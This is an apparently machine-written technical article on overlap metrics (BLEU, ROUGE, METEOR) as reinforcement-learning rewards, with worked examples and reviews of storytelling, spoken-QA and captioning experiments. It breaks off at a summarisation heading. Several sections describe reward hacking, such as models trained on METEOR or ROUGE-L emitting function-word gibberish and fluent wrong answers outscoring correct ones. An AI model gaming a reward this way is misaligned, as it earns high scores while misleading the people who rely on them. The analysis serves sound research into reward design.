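# BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and molecular fragment similarity as reinforcement-learning rewards for language models

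## How overlap scores work and how they become rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After initial training on general text, developers usually fine-tune the model for the work they want it to do. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce, token by token, answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

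One cheap way to produce a reward is to compare a model's answer with a reference, an answer that a person or a model wrote earlier for the same prompt. An overlap score measures how much of the answer's wording matches the reference. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation introduced the best-known overlap scores, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, between 2002 and 2005 to measure progress without paying people to read every output. Researchers have since used such scores as rewards for storytelling, spoken question answering, summarisation, translation, instruction following, code and the description of molecules. For designing molecules, they have built similar scores based on the structural pieces that two molecules share.

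Overlap scores are fast to compute, require no trained judge, and give partial credit to partly correct answers. However, they also give partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference. The harm this causes depends on how the score is calculated and how the learning algorithm uses it.

### BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

IBM researchers published BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to score machine translations. It starts from precision, the share of the answer's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. To prevent an answer from scoring well by repeating words, BLEU clips the counts, so that each n-gram is credited at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, the answer "the the the" has a single-word precision of 2/3, where unclipped counts would give 1. With several references, the limit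 is the highest count in any one of them.

Precision alone also favours very short answers, and a brevity penalty (BP) makes up for that. The full formula is

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where $p_n$ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally equal, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the precisions. Standard BLEU goes up to runs of four words; BLEU-2 stops at pairs. If the reference has nine words and ends in "lactic acid", the two-word answer "lactic acid" has perfect precision, a brevity penalty of $e^{-3.5}$, and a BLEU-2 of 0.03.

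BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any factor is zero. In a test set of thousands of sentences, some four-word run almost always matches. A single sentence often has no such match, and it then scores 0 however many of its shorter runs match. Computing BLEU for one sentence therefore requires smoothing the counts. NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, offers several rules, including replacing a zero count with a small constant, replacing the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on, or adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the precision.

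ROUGE is a family of scores introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries. Whereas BLEU is based on precision, ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $\ell$ words, precision is $P=\ell/c$, recall is $R=\ell/r$, and the ROUGE-L score in its usual balanced form is $2PR/(P+R)$. Because gaps are allowed, inserting one word into the answer lowers ROUGE-L very little, but it breaks every n-gram of two or more words that spans the insertion point.

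METEOR grew out of complaints that Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, made about BLEU, chiefly that it ignores recall and measures word order only indirectly, through longer n-grams. METEOR first aligns the two texts, pairing each word with at most one word on the other side. By default it pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms according to WordNet, a lexical database. If several alignments pair equally many words, METEOR keeps the one with the fewest crossings. From the paired words it computes precision and recall and combines them:

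$$F_{mean}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P},\qquad \text{Penalty}=0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^{3},\qquad \text{METEOR}=F_{mean}\,(1-\text{Penalty})$$

The mean weights recall much more heavily than precision. An answer with precision 0.5 and recall 1 has an $F_{mean}$ of 0.91, and one with those values swapped has 0.53. A chunk is a stretch of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the output is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". All six output words match, in two chunks, so the penalty is 0.02 and the score is 0.85. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, later tuned the formula's initial constants against human judgements. For adequacy and fluency combined, the largest possible penalty fell from 0.5 to 0.28 and the exponent from 3 to 0.83. Because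 of the lower exponent, an answer with only a few breaks in word order is penalised more than before. In the "president" example, the penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.11. The correlation with the combined judgements on their English test data rose only from 0.570 to 0.578.

BLEU and ROUGE were first used to compare systems over whole test sets, where the noise in single sentences averages out, rather than to grade single answers. METEOR was designed to score single sentences, but on Chinese-to-English output its correlation with human judgement was 0.964 across systems and only 0.331 sentence by sentence.

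### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

The following example is constructed. The reference describes lactate, the ion that remains when lactic acid gives up a proton.

- Reference: "the molecule is the conjugate base of lactic acid"
- Wrong answer: "the molecule is the conjugate acid of lactic acid"
- Correct paraphrase: "this is lactate lactic acid after losing a proton"

A conjugate acid forms when a molecule gains a proton, so the wrong answer names a different ion with the opposite charge. The paraphrase is chemically correct and has no punctuation, which keeps the counting simple. All three texts have nine words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and precision equals recall.

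| | Wrong answer | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Word pairs matched | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| BLEU-2 | √(8/9 × 6/8) = 0.82 | √(3/9 × 1/8) = 0.20 |
| Longest common subsequence | 8 words | 3 words |
| ROUGE-L | 8/9 = 0.89 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| METEOR matches and chunks | 8 words, 2 chunks | 3 words, 2 chunks |
| METEOR | 0.88 | 0.28 |

The wrong answer contains "acid" twice and the reference contains it once, so clipping allows only one match. Every other word matches, and so does every word pair except "conjugate acid" and "acid of". The paraphrase matches the reference on three words, "is", "lactic" and "acid", and on one pair, "lactic acid".

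The word "base" decides whether the answer is true, but it counts for one ninth of the single-word total, the same as "of". An answer that replaces "lactic" with "citric" and otherwise keeps the reference names a different compound, yet it also has a BLEU-2 of 0.82 and a ROUGE-L of 0.89. METEOR's synonym matching does not help the paraphrase, because METEOR pairs single words, and "conjugate base of" and "after losing a proton" are equivalent as phrases.

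With standard four-word BLEU, the gap between the wrong answer and the correct paraphrase depends on the smoothing. Without smoothing, the wrong answer scores 0.60 and the paraphrase scores 0, because the paraphrase has no matching run of three words. Replacing zero counts with 0.1 raises the paraphrase's score to 0.06, the halving rule raises it to 0.11, and adding 1 to the counts for pairs and longer runs raises it to 0.19 (and the wrong answer's to 0.66). The choice of smoothing method, usually a software default, can change a correct answer's reward about threefold.

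Adding references is the usual remedy, and it narrows the gap. If a second reference is "lactic acid after losing a proton", the paraphrase now matches on seven of its nine words and five of its eight word pairs. Its BLEU-2 rises from 0.20 to 0.70, which is still below the wrong answer's unchanged score of 0.82.

This example was hand-picked, with a short answer whose meaning depends on one word. In longer answers to general questions, correct answers tend to share more wording with a good reference than incorrect ones do. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found BLEU almost as good as trained reward models at picking the answer that people prefer. Chemical descriptions are much closer to the hand-picked example, because they consist mostly of stock phrases around a few words that determine the meaning.

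### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning on an overlap score, the model samples answers to a prompt, and a program scores each one against the reference. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. The algorithm uses the value of the score but doesn't need its derivative, so even a simple count of matching words can serve as the reward.

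A score of 0.4 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. From the reward $r_i$ of each answer $i$, the algorithm subtracts this average, $\mu$, and divides the result by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage:

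$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage.

If the wrong lactate answer and the correct paraphrase form a group of two, with BLEU-2 as the reward, their mean score is 0.51. Each score is 0.31 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.31, so the wrong answer gets +1 and the correct one gets −1. These values use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the number of answers; dividing by one less gives +0.71 and −0.71. ROUGE-L or METEOR would produce the same numbers, because only the order of the scores matters in a group of two. Even scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would become +1 and −1. The update then makes "acid" more likely after "conjugate" and makes the model less likely to call the ion "lactate", which is its correct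 name.

Larger groups reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the model also samples the reference word for word, which scores 1, the three advantages are +0.96 for the reference, +0.42 for the wrong answer and −1.38 for the paraphrase. Training now favors the reference most, but it still makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct paraphrase less likely.

An exact-match reward, which gives 1 for reproducing the reference and 0 for anything else, would have given both answers in the original pair a zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that when most answers in a group have the same score, their advantages shrink towards zero and the group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of the answers were wrong. The strongest practical argument for overlap scores is that they avoid this problem by giving different scores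 to almost any two answers. On a hard task, a model may never match the reference in its first thousands of attempts, and an exact-match reward then gives it nothing to learn from.

However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the rewards for those answers vary little. With an overlap score, answers that are all wrong still receive slightly different scores because their filler words differ. GRPO turns those small differences into full-sized advantages and trains on them.

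The full objective that GRPO maximises has two more parts:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{mean}_{i}\ \text{mean}_{t}\,\big(m_{i,t}-\beta D_{KL}\big)\Big],\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)$$

The inner mean runs over the tokens $t$ of an answer and the outer one over the answers $i$ in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it had when the model sampled the answer, and clip holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once that ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, further movement earns nothing, so no single batch can change the model very much. (This clipping has nothing to do with BLEU's clipped counts.)

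The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the model for moving away from its state before reinforcement learning, usually the model produced by SFT. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, then $u$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. The DeepSeek team used 64 answers per question and set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. With that coefficient, the penalty for the doubling is about 0.008, while advantages are typically around 1. In the iterative version of the algorithm, the current model becomes the new point of comparison at the start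 of each round.

The KL penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without serving the reward's purpose. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how models in early work with overlap rewards produced non-fluent language that maximised the score. A KL penalty is well suited to that failure because a model fresh from SFT gives garbled text a very low probability, so moving towards it incurs a large penalty. It does much less to prevent the error in the lactate example. "Conjugate acid of lactic acid" is fluent and sounds like chemistry, and the starting model may well have given it nearly as high a probability as the correct answer, so a shift towards it would incur little penalty.

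Some recent work leaves the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it, using a rule-based check of each answer as its reward. Both train models on mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the known result. Because that reward is nearly the goal itself, letting the model change a lot in pursuit of it is less risky. The case for omitting the penalty is weaker with an overlap score, since the penalty is the only part of the objective that does not derive from resemblance to the reference.

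### What an unsure model learns to write

The lactate example has one prompt with one known reference. A different problem arises when the model cannot identify which of several references applies. This can happen when the training data contain near-identical prompts with different answers, or when the model cannot extract the relevant detail from the prompt.

In this second constructed example, an answer is a set of three pieces, which may be n-grams or, for molecules, structural fragments. Its overlap with a reference is the number of shared pieces divided by three. The references {a,c,x}, {a,b,y} and {b,c,z} are equally likely. The model can write one of them or the blend {a,b,c}, which is not a reference.

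| Answer | Overlap with {a,c,x} | Overlap with {a,b,y} | Overlap with {b,c,z} | Expected overlap | Expected exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend {a,b,c} | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Reference {a,c,x} | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |

By symmetry, the other two references also have an expected overlap of 5/9. A model that maximises expected overlap therefore writes the blend, even though it is the only answer in the table that is certain to be wrong. Under exact match, the blend has an expected reward of 0 and each reference has an expected reward of 1/3.

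The reason is general. For an answer $S$ with $k$ pieces and a reference $R$ of the same size,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}(S,R)]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in S}\Pr(p\in R)$$

Each piece adds its own probability of being in the reference to the sum, regardless of whether the pieces ever occur together. The best answer is therefore the $k$ pieces that are individually most likely. Here a, b and c each have probability 2/3, while x, y and z each have 1/3. Exact match instead maximises the probability of the whole set.

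Suppose the model gives {a,c,x} probability $q$ and splits the rest evenly between the other two references. Replacing x with b in the answer swaps a piece that is in the reference with probability $q$ for one that is in it with probability $1-q$, so the blend has the higher expected overlap until the model is more than half sure of {a,c,x}. The usual similarity measures for molecules divide the overlap by the number of distinct pieces in the two sets together. This narrows the gap, but the blend still scores higher when the three references are equally likely, with an expected 1/2 against 7/15 for a true reference.

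GRPO's standardisation does not change the direction either. In a group containing only the blend and {a,c,x}, the blend gets an advantage of −1 when {a,c,x} is the reference. Under each of the other two references, the blend scores 2/3 against 1/3 and gets +1, so its average advantage is +1/3. With exact match, the blend still gets −1 when {a,c,x} is the reference, but both outputs score zero under the other two references. The blend's advantage is then 0 in those two cases, and its average is −1/3.

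In real text the pieces overlap, and a blend tends to lose its longer n-grams where wording from one reference meets wording from another. A score that weighs long runs therefore penalizes blends more than one that counts single words. Exact match is the extreme case, where the run is the entire answer. Relying on longer runs also raises the risk, described above, that no sampled answer scores above zero.

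Blending possible answers can improve a summary. If three people would summarise an article differently, a summary of the points most of them would mention may be better than any of the three. Blending doesn't work for identifying a compound, because combining three candidate structures usually produces a fourth structure that matches none of them.

### Overlap scores and reward models

The main alternative source of rewards is a reward model, a network trained to score answers, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics such as BLEU are two versions of the same idea, since both give generated text a score meant to approximate human judgement.

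In his account, overlap rewards came first, as a way to fix two problems with SFT. During SFT the model always sees the correct preceding words, but in use it sees only the words it has generated. Developers also trained models to predict tokens but evaluated them with BLEU or ROUGE. Using the metric itself as the reward was meant to fix both problems, and by 2018 researchers had tried it in translation, captioning and summarisation. When the outputs lost fluency, they mixed the SFT objective back in or wrote extra rewards by hand. Reward hacking fell considerably with later metrics that compare meaning rather than wording. One of these, the trained metric BLEURT, appeared in 2020 and was used as a reward by 2021.

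Reward models developed separately from overlap-based rewards. Researchers first trained them on human preferences for game playing and robotics in 2017 and applied them to summarisation in 2020. Gehrmann observes that the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained in this way, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation. He also counted citations from 2021 to 2025, using up to 300 papers per field per year, and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one field to the other. He identified the fields by keywords in titles and abstracts, which is crude, but the pattern held in every year.

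The separation matters because the newer tool is not better at everything. Gehrmann ran a small test on a translation benchmark for reward models, in which the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, scored 86% on English-to-Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o. On Chinese-to-English, it scored 59%, against 77% for GPT-4o. The specialised metric is therefore not a general replacement, but it is a strong option for some tasks, and reward-model researchers had not thought to try it.

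Reward models can learn from their training data to give higher scores to answers that are long, sound confident or have an attractive style. An overlap score has no such learned biases, but it needs a reference for every prompt and rewards an answer only for using that reference's words.

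## Training on one metric at a time: visual storytelling and spoken question answering

Training on an overlap score usually raises that score, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the answers have improved. A more informative experiment is to train copies of one model on different scores and then measure every copy on all of them. The other scores should rise too if the answers have improved in general, and stay flat or fall if the model has only exploited one formula. In one such experiment in 2018, a small storytelling model learned to write gibberish under two of four rewards. In another in 2025, a much larger speech model improved on every score under all five rewards. The BLEU reward gave the best overall result. Compared with it, each of the other four gave a small gain on its own metric but a larger loss in BLEU.

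### Stories for photo albums

In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked on visual storytelling, in which a model receives five photos from an album and writes a short story about them, usually one sentence per photo. Their dataset, VIST, has about 40,000 training stories and 5,050 test stories, and each album comes with five reference stories by different people. Storytellers add feelings and events that the photos don't show, so the references can have little in common. For one set of photos of two children, one person wrote about a brother and sister excited for their first day of school, and another wrote about siblings who aren't speaking and then make up.

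A pretrained image network converts each photo into features, a recurrent network reads the five sets of features in order, and five decoders with shared weights write the sentences in parallel. Wang and colleagues trained this model first with SFT and then with REINFORCE, which makes a sampled story more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. Each REINFORCE run used one metric as the reward, either BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L or CIDEr. CIDEr is a captioning score that compares n-grams with several references and gives little weight to n-grams that are common throughout the dataset.

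In one test, workers saw a human story and a machine story and had to pick the human one. The last column below gives the percentage of judgements in which they picked the machine's. All other scores are multiplied by 100.

| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.3 | 38.2 | 22.5 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
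| BLEU reward | 62.1 | 38.0 | 22.6 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| METEOR reward | 68.1 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 | not tested |
| ROUGE-L reward | 58.1 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | not tested |
| CIDEr reward | 61.9 | 37.8 | 22.5 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
| Learned reward (AREL) | 63.8 | 39.1 | 23.2 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

The METEOR reward raised the METEOR score by 5.4 points, but BLEU-4 halved and CIDEr fell almost to zero. The model wrote sentences such as "They were to be a of the." The ROUGE-L reward gave even worse results, with a sample output that consists of "we the was a . and to the ." written four times.

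BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L also rose under the METEOR reward, so an evaluation using only those three metrics would have shown improvement on all of them.

### Why strings of common words score well

The two human stories about the children can be used to check how the formulas score gibberish. The table uses the school story, which has 57 words, as the only reference and scores two texts against it: the other person's story about the same photos, and the sample that Wang and colleagues print from their METEOR-trained model. The sample mentions nothing in the photos. The table uses the original METEOR formula, counts only identical words as matches, ignores punctuation, and takes the alignment with the fewest chunks.

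| | Human story | METEOR-trained gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 words | 38 words |
| Words matched | 15 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Recall | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Chunks | 13 | 15 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The gibberish scores well above the human story. Of its 20 matches, 19 are function words such as "to", "were" and "the", and the other is "lot". The human story matches "brother", "sister" and "happy", but METEOR's original formula doesn't weight those words more heavily than function words.

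Almost any English story of this length contains several instances of "the", "to", "they" and "were". A model that writes those words repeatedly will match most of them, which raises recall. The surplus copies lower precision, but precision has much less weight in METEOR's mean. The order penalty is too weak to compensate. Because it cubes the ratio of chunks to matches, 15 chunks among 20 matches lower the gibberish's score by only 21%. The human story loses 33% because fewer of its matched words are adjacent. With several references, Banerjee and Lavie score the text against each one and keep the best result, so a generic string has five chances to match a story in each album.

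Later versions of METEOR address part of this. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) gives content words three times the weight of function words in English, which lowers the recall of a string of function words. But its order penalty, $0.6\,(\text{chunks}/\text{matches})^{0.2}$, barely distinguishes scrambled text from ordered text. Under both this formula and the original, a text with 15 chunks among 20 matches scores about 80% as high as a text with 5 chunks and the same matches.

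ROUGE-L has a different weakness, which is that it allows gaps between matched words. Excluding punctuation, the ROUGE-trained sample has 28 words, only six of them distinct. The school story contains "the", "and", "to" and "a" 11 times, and the sample matches 10 of these in the right order. Its ROUGE-L is therefore 20/(28+57), or 0.24. The longest common subsequence of the two human stories is 11 words, which gives a score of 0.25. A fixed string that can be produced without seeing the photos therefore scores about as well as a story by a person who saw them.

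This is what we would expect from the constructed example of the unsure model. When a photo album has many possible stories, the words most likely to appear in any one reference are function words.

BLEU requires longer runs of matching words, so it is much harder to exploit in this way. The METEOR-trained gibberish shares one three-word run with the school story ("a lot of") and no four-word run. But the human story about the same photos shares no three-word run with the school story, so its BLEU-3 is zero. Wang and colleagues found large numbers of test stories with BLEU-3 or CIDEr near zero, many of them sensible. One was a simple, repetitive but coherent account of a restaurant visit, scored against a reference that praised the chicken and the colourful fruit. So many scores near zero gave REINFORCE little training signal, which is probably why the BLEU reward left the model almost unchanged.

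Training with the CIDEr reward also left all seven automatic scores within 0.6 points of the SFT model's. Yet workers judged the resulting stories to be human-written 13.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the SFT model. With 750 judgements per model, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The stories had become worse in some way that the automatic scores did not reflect.

### A reward learned from the stories themselves

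Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the formula with a reward model, in a method they call AREL (Adversarial REward Learning). A small convolutional network reads each sentence together with its photo and gives it a score. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the reward model learns to give human stories higher scores than the storyteller's current output. In the other, the storyteller learns to raise its score. Each sampled story $W$ is weighted by

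$$R(W)-\log \pi(W)-b$$

where $R$ is the learned reward, $\pi(W)$ is the probability that the storyteller gives to the story, and $b$ is a baseline. This setup opposes gibberish in two ways. The term $-\log\pi(W)$ is a bonus for improbable stories, and it shrinks to zero if the model always writes the same string. The reward model also keeps training, so if the storyteller discovers a string with an undeservedly high score, that string soon becomes an example of what to mark down.

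AREL scored only 0.2 points higher than SFT on METEOR and 0.7 higher on CIDEr. Human judges saw a much larger difference. They took AREL's stories for human ones in 38.4% of judgements. In direct comparisons with the BLEU-trained model, they chose AREL's story as the more relevant one 55.8% of the time and the BLEU-trained model's 27.9% of the time; the rest were ties. The margins for expressiveness and concreteness were slightly wider. Five judges assessed each of 150 albums, but they never saw the METEOR-trained or ROUGE-trained models' stories.

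However, a learned reward did not make the stories good. Modi and Parde (2019), in *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, retrained AREL and read its output. Sentences were repeated in 19.7% of the stories, and 29% had lines that read like captions, such as "this is a picture of a woman". They attribute the repetition to the parallel decoders, none of which has access to the others' output. They also confirmed that many stories with a CIDEr or BLEU-4 of zero were sensible. One AREL story about a wedding repeated a sentence about flowers but had a CIDEr of 20.9, more than double the model's average.

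Later work on visual storytelling continued to move away from overlap-based rewards. *What Makes A Good Story?* (2019) trained a model on a combination of relevance, coherence and expressiveness rewards, though its BLEU-trained baseline scored higher on METEOR, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4.

### Spoken questions and written answers

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of comparison on a modern model. The IBM team trained Granite Speech, a language model that takes speech and text as input and outputs text. The main task was spoken question answering on LibriSQA, where the model receives a recording of an audiobook passage and a written question about it, and generates a free-form answer. LibriSQA has about 107,000 training samples and about 2,500 test samples. The team set aside a fifth of the training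 samples for validation. A language model wrote the questions and the reference answers.

The team used GRPO with groups of eight answers and a KL coefficient of 0.02, half the value in *DeepSeekMath*. They averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group, so long answers carry more weight than in the original formula. The first two rows of the table are the released two-billion-parameter model and the same model after SFT. The other rows are GRPO runs with different rewards. None of the runs used BERTScore as a reward. BERTScore compares words through a language model's internal representations, so a synonym can raise the score.

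| Training | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.74 | 53.01 | 56.66 | 40.25 | 51.26 | 91.17 | 53.35 |
| SFT | 40.88 | 64.64 | 65.13 | 49.07 | 61.50 | 94.15 | 62.56 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 68.48 | 68.56 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 94.45 | 65.77 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | 60.65 | 68.87 | 53.45 | 64.76 | 93.54 | 63.35 |
| ROUGE-2 reward | 37.82 | 58.87 | 68.59 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 93.52 | 63.04 |
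| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 59.27 | 68.68 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 93.56 | 63.12 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 70.25 | 66.99 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 94.04 | 63.89 |

Every reward produced the best result on its own metric. Compared with BLEU training, the gains were small and the price in BLEU was high:

| Reward | Gain on its own metric over BLEU training | Loss of BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.31 | 6.09 |
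| ROUGE-2 | 0.80 | 7.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 6.95 |
| METEOR | 1.77 | 7.21 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT less consistently than the averages suggest. Only the model trained with the BLEU reward beat SFT on all six scores. The models trained with ROUGE rewards scored below SFT on BLEU, BERTScore and METEOR, and the model trained with the METEOR reward scored below SFT on BLEU and BERTScore.

Answer length may explain much of this pattern. The ROUGE-trained models lost 8 to 10 points on METEOR, which depends mainly on recall, and 6 to 7 points on BLEU, which has a brevity penalty. Shorter answers would be expected to lower both scores. The METEOR-trained model scored higher on METEOR and lower on ROUGE and BLEU, as would be expected if its answers had become longer. This is a guess, because Elmakies and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but it would be easy to check by measuring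 them.

They conclude that BLEU is the best of the five rewards because it has the highest average. That average includes BLEU itself, but the BLEU-trained model still comes first without it, averaging 69.9 over the other five scores, while the second-place METEOR-trained model averages 69.1. They didn't try a mixture of scores as the reward. In text translation, *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (2022) found that training on the average of six scores gave better results on all six than training on BLEU alone, though the gain in BLEU was only 0.1 points.

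With BLEU as the reward, GRPO also outperformed SFT on a larger model and a second task. The eight-billion-parameter Granite went from a BLEU of 17.85 on LibriSQA to 42.34 with SFT and 46.40 with GRPO. In translating English speech into German text, SFT lowered its BLEU from 32.48 to 31.62, while GRPO raised it to 35.08. Preliminary runs on speech recognition, where each recording has only one correct transcript, brought only minor gains. GRPO needed more computation than SFT, up to 24 hours on four H100 processors for the smaller model, but Elmakies and colleagues found that giving SFT a similar amount hardly improved its results.

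They also tried including the reference as one of the eight answers in each group. This raised BLEU in translation but lowered it in question answering. They suggest that Granite had already learned to translate speech and could use the reference as an anchor, whereas spoken question answering was new to it and an answer it had not generated made training less stable.

All six scores measure how closely an answer matches the reference, not whether it is correct, and no person judged the outputs. An answer that named the wrong character but otherwise matched the reference would lose very little on any of them. Both SFT and GRPO also train the model towards the phrasing of the language model that wrote the references. A rise of four BLEU points over SFT could therefore come from more correct answers, closer imitation of that phrasing, or both. Having a person mark a few hundred answers right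 or wrong would have helped to separate the two.

### Why one model wrote gibberish and the other did not

The two experiments differ in almost everything, including the algorithm, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause. Other experiments give some evidence on three of the differences: the KL penalty, the starting model and the references.

Wang and colleagues describe no KL penalty in their metric-reward runs. Elmakies and colleagues used one, and their training diverged when its coefficient was zero, especially on the larger datasets, while values above 0.02 held the reward down. Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, saw a similar effect when the reward was a classifier's score for how positive a film review is. Removing the penalty raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.84 but made the text less natural, and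 perplexity (how improbable another language model finds the text) rose from 33.8 to 41.9. A KL penalty most strongly discourages garbled text like the gibberish in the storytelling runs.

The starting model matters even with a penalty in place. Sifa and colleagues also trained T5, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters, to write a sentence that contains a given set of words. They trained with each reward separately, starting once from the pretrained model and once from a version that had already been through SFT. The results of the METEOR runs with PPO are below. Their CIDEr scores are on a different scale from those in the storytelling table.

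| T5 training | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.329 | 0.438 | 0.321 | 16.4 |
| METEOR reward without SFT | 0.088 | 0.308 | 0.220 | 7.3 |
| METEOR reward after SFT | 0.342 | 0.450 | 0.327 | 16.8 |

Without SFT, the model learned to repeat the input words. The KL penalty couldn't prevent this because it only kept the model close to a starting point that was bad at the task. After SFT, the METEOR reward raised all four scores a little, but human raters did not rate the models with SFT and reinforcement learning above the model with SFT alone on this task. In a separate comparison between a METEOR-trained model and a model trained on a reward learned from human choices, crowdworkers preferred the METEOR-trained model's output 587 times and the other model's output 682 times.

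Wang and colleagues started from an SFT model, but it was a small recurrent network trained on about 40,000 stories. Granite had trained on far more text and speech before GRPO began. This probably made it less likely to learn to produce gibberish, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model samples, and a model with that much training would rarely sample gibberish. No one has tested this by changing only the starting model.

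The reference texts may matter most. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained a captioning model on four scores, one at a time. They too used a small recurrent model, a form of REINFORCE and no KL penalty, and each photo had five reference captions.

| Captioning reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
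| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

The ROUGE-L reward, which badly degraded the storytelling model, improved all four scores here. Captions are about one sentence long, and five people who describe the same photo tend to name the same objects. A model that mentions the dog and the frisbee therefore has a good chance of matching several references, and training is less likely to push it towards function words. LibriSQA has only one reference per question, but the passage and the question largely determine that reference's content, so a good model can predict its content words. Storytelling references include details that even a perfect model could not predict from the photos, such as whether the siblings had quarrelled.

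METEOR was the most harmful reward for captions. Training on it raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by 10.4 and BLEU-4 by 3.3. Training on CIDEr achieved most of the same METEOR gain and raised all the other metrics. T5's results after SFT show that a METEOR reward does not always cause this kind of damage. This matters for chemistry, where researchers have also used METEOR alone as a reward for describing molecules.

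## ROUGE as the reward in summarisation

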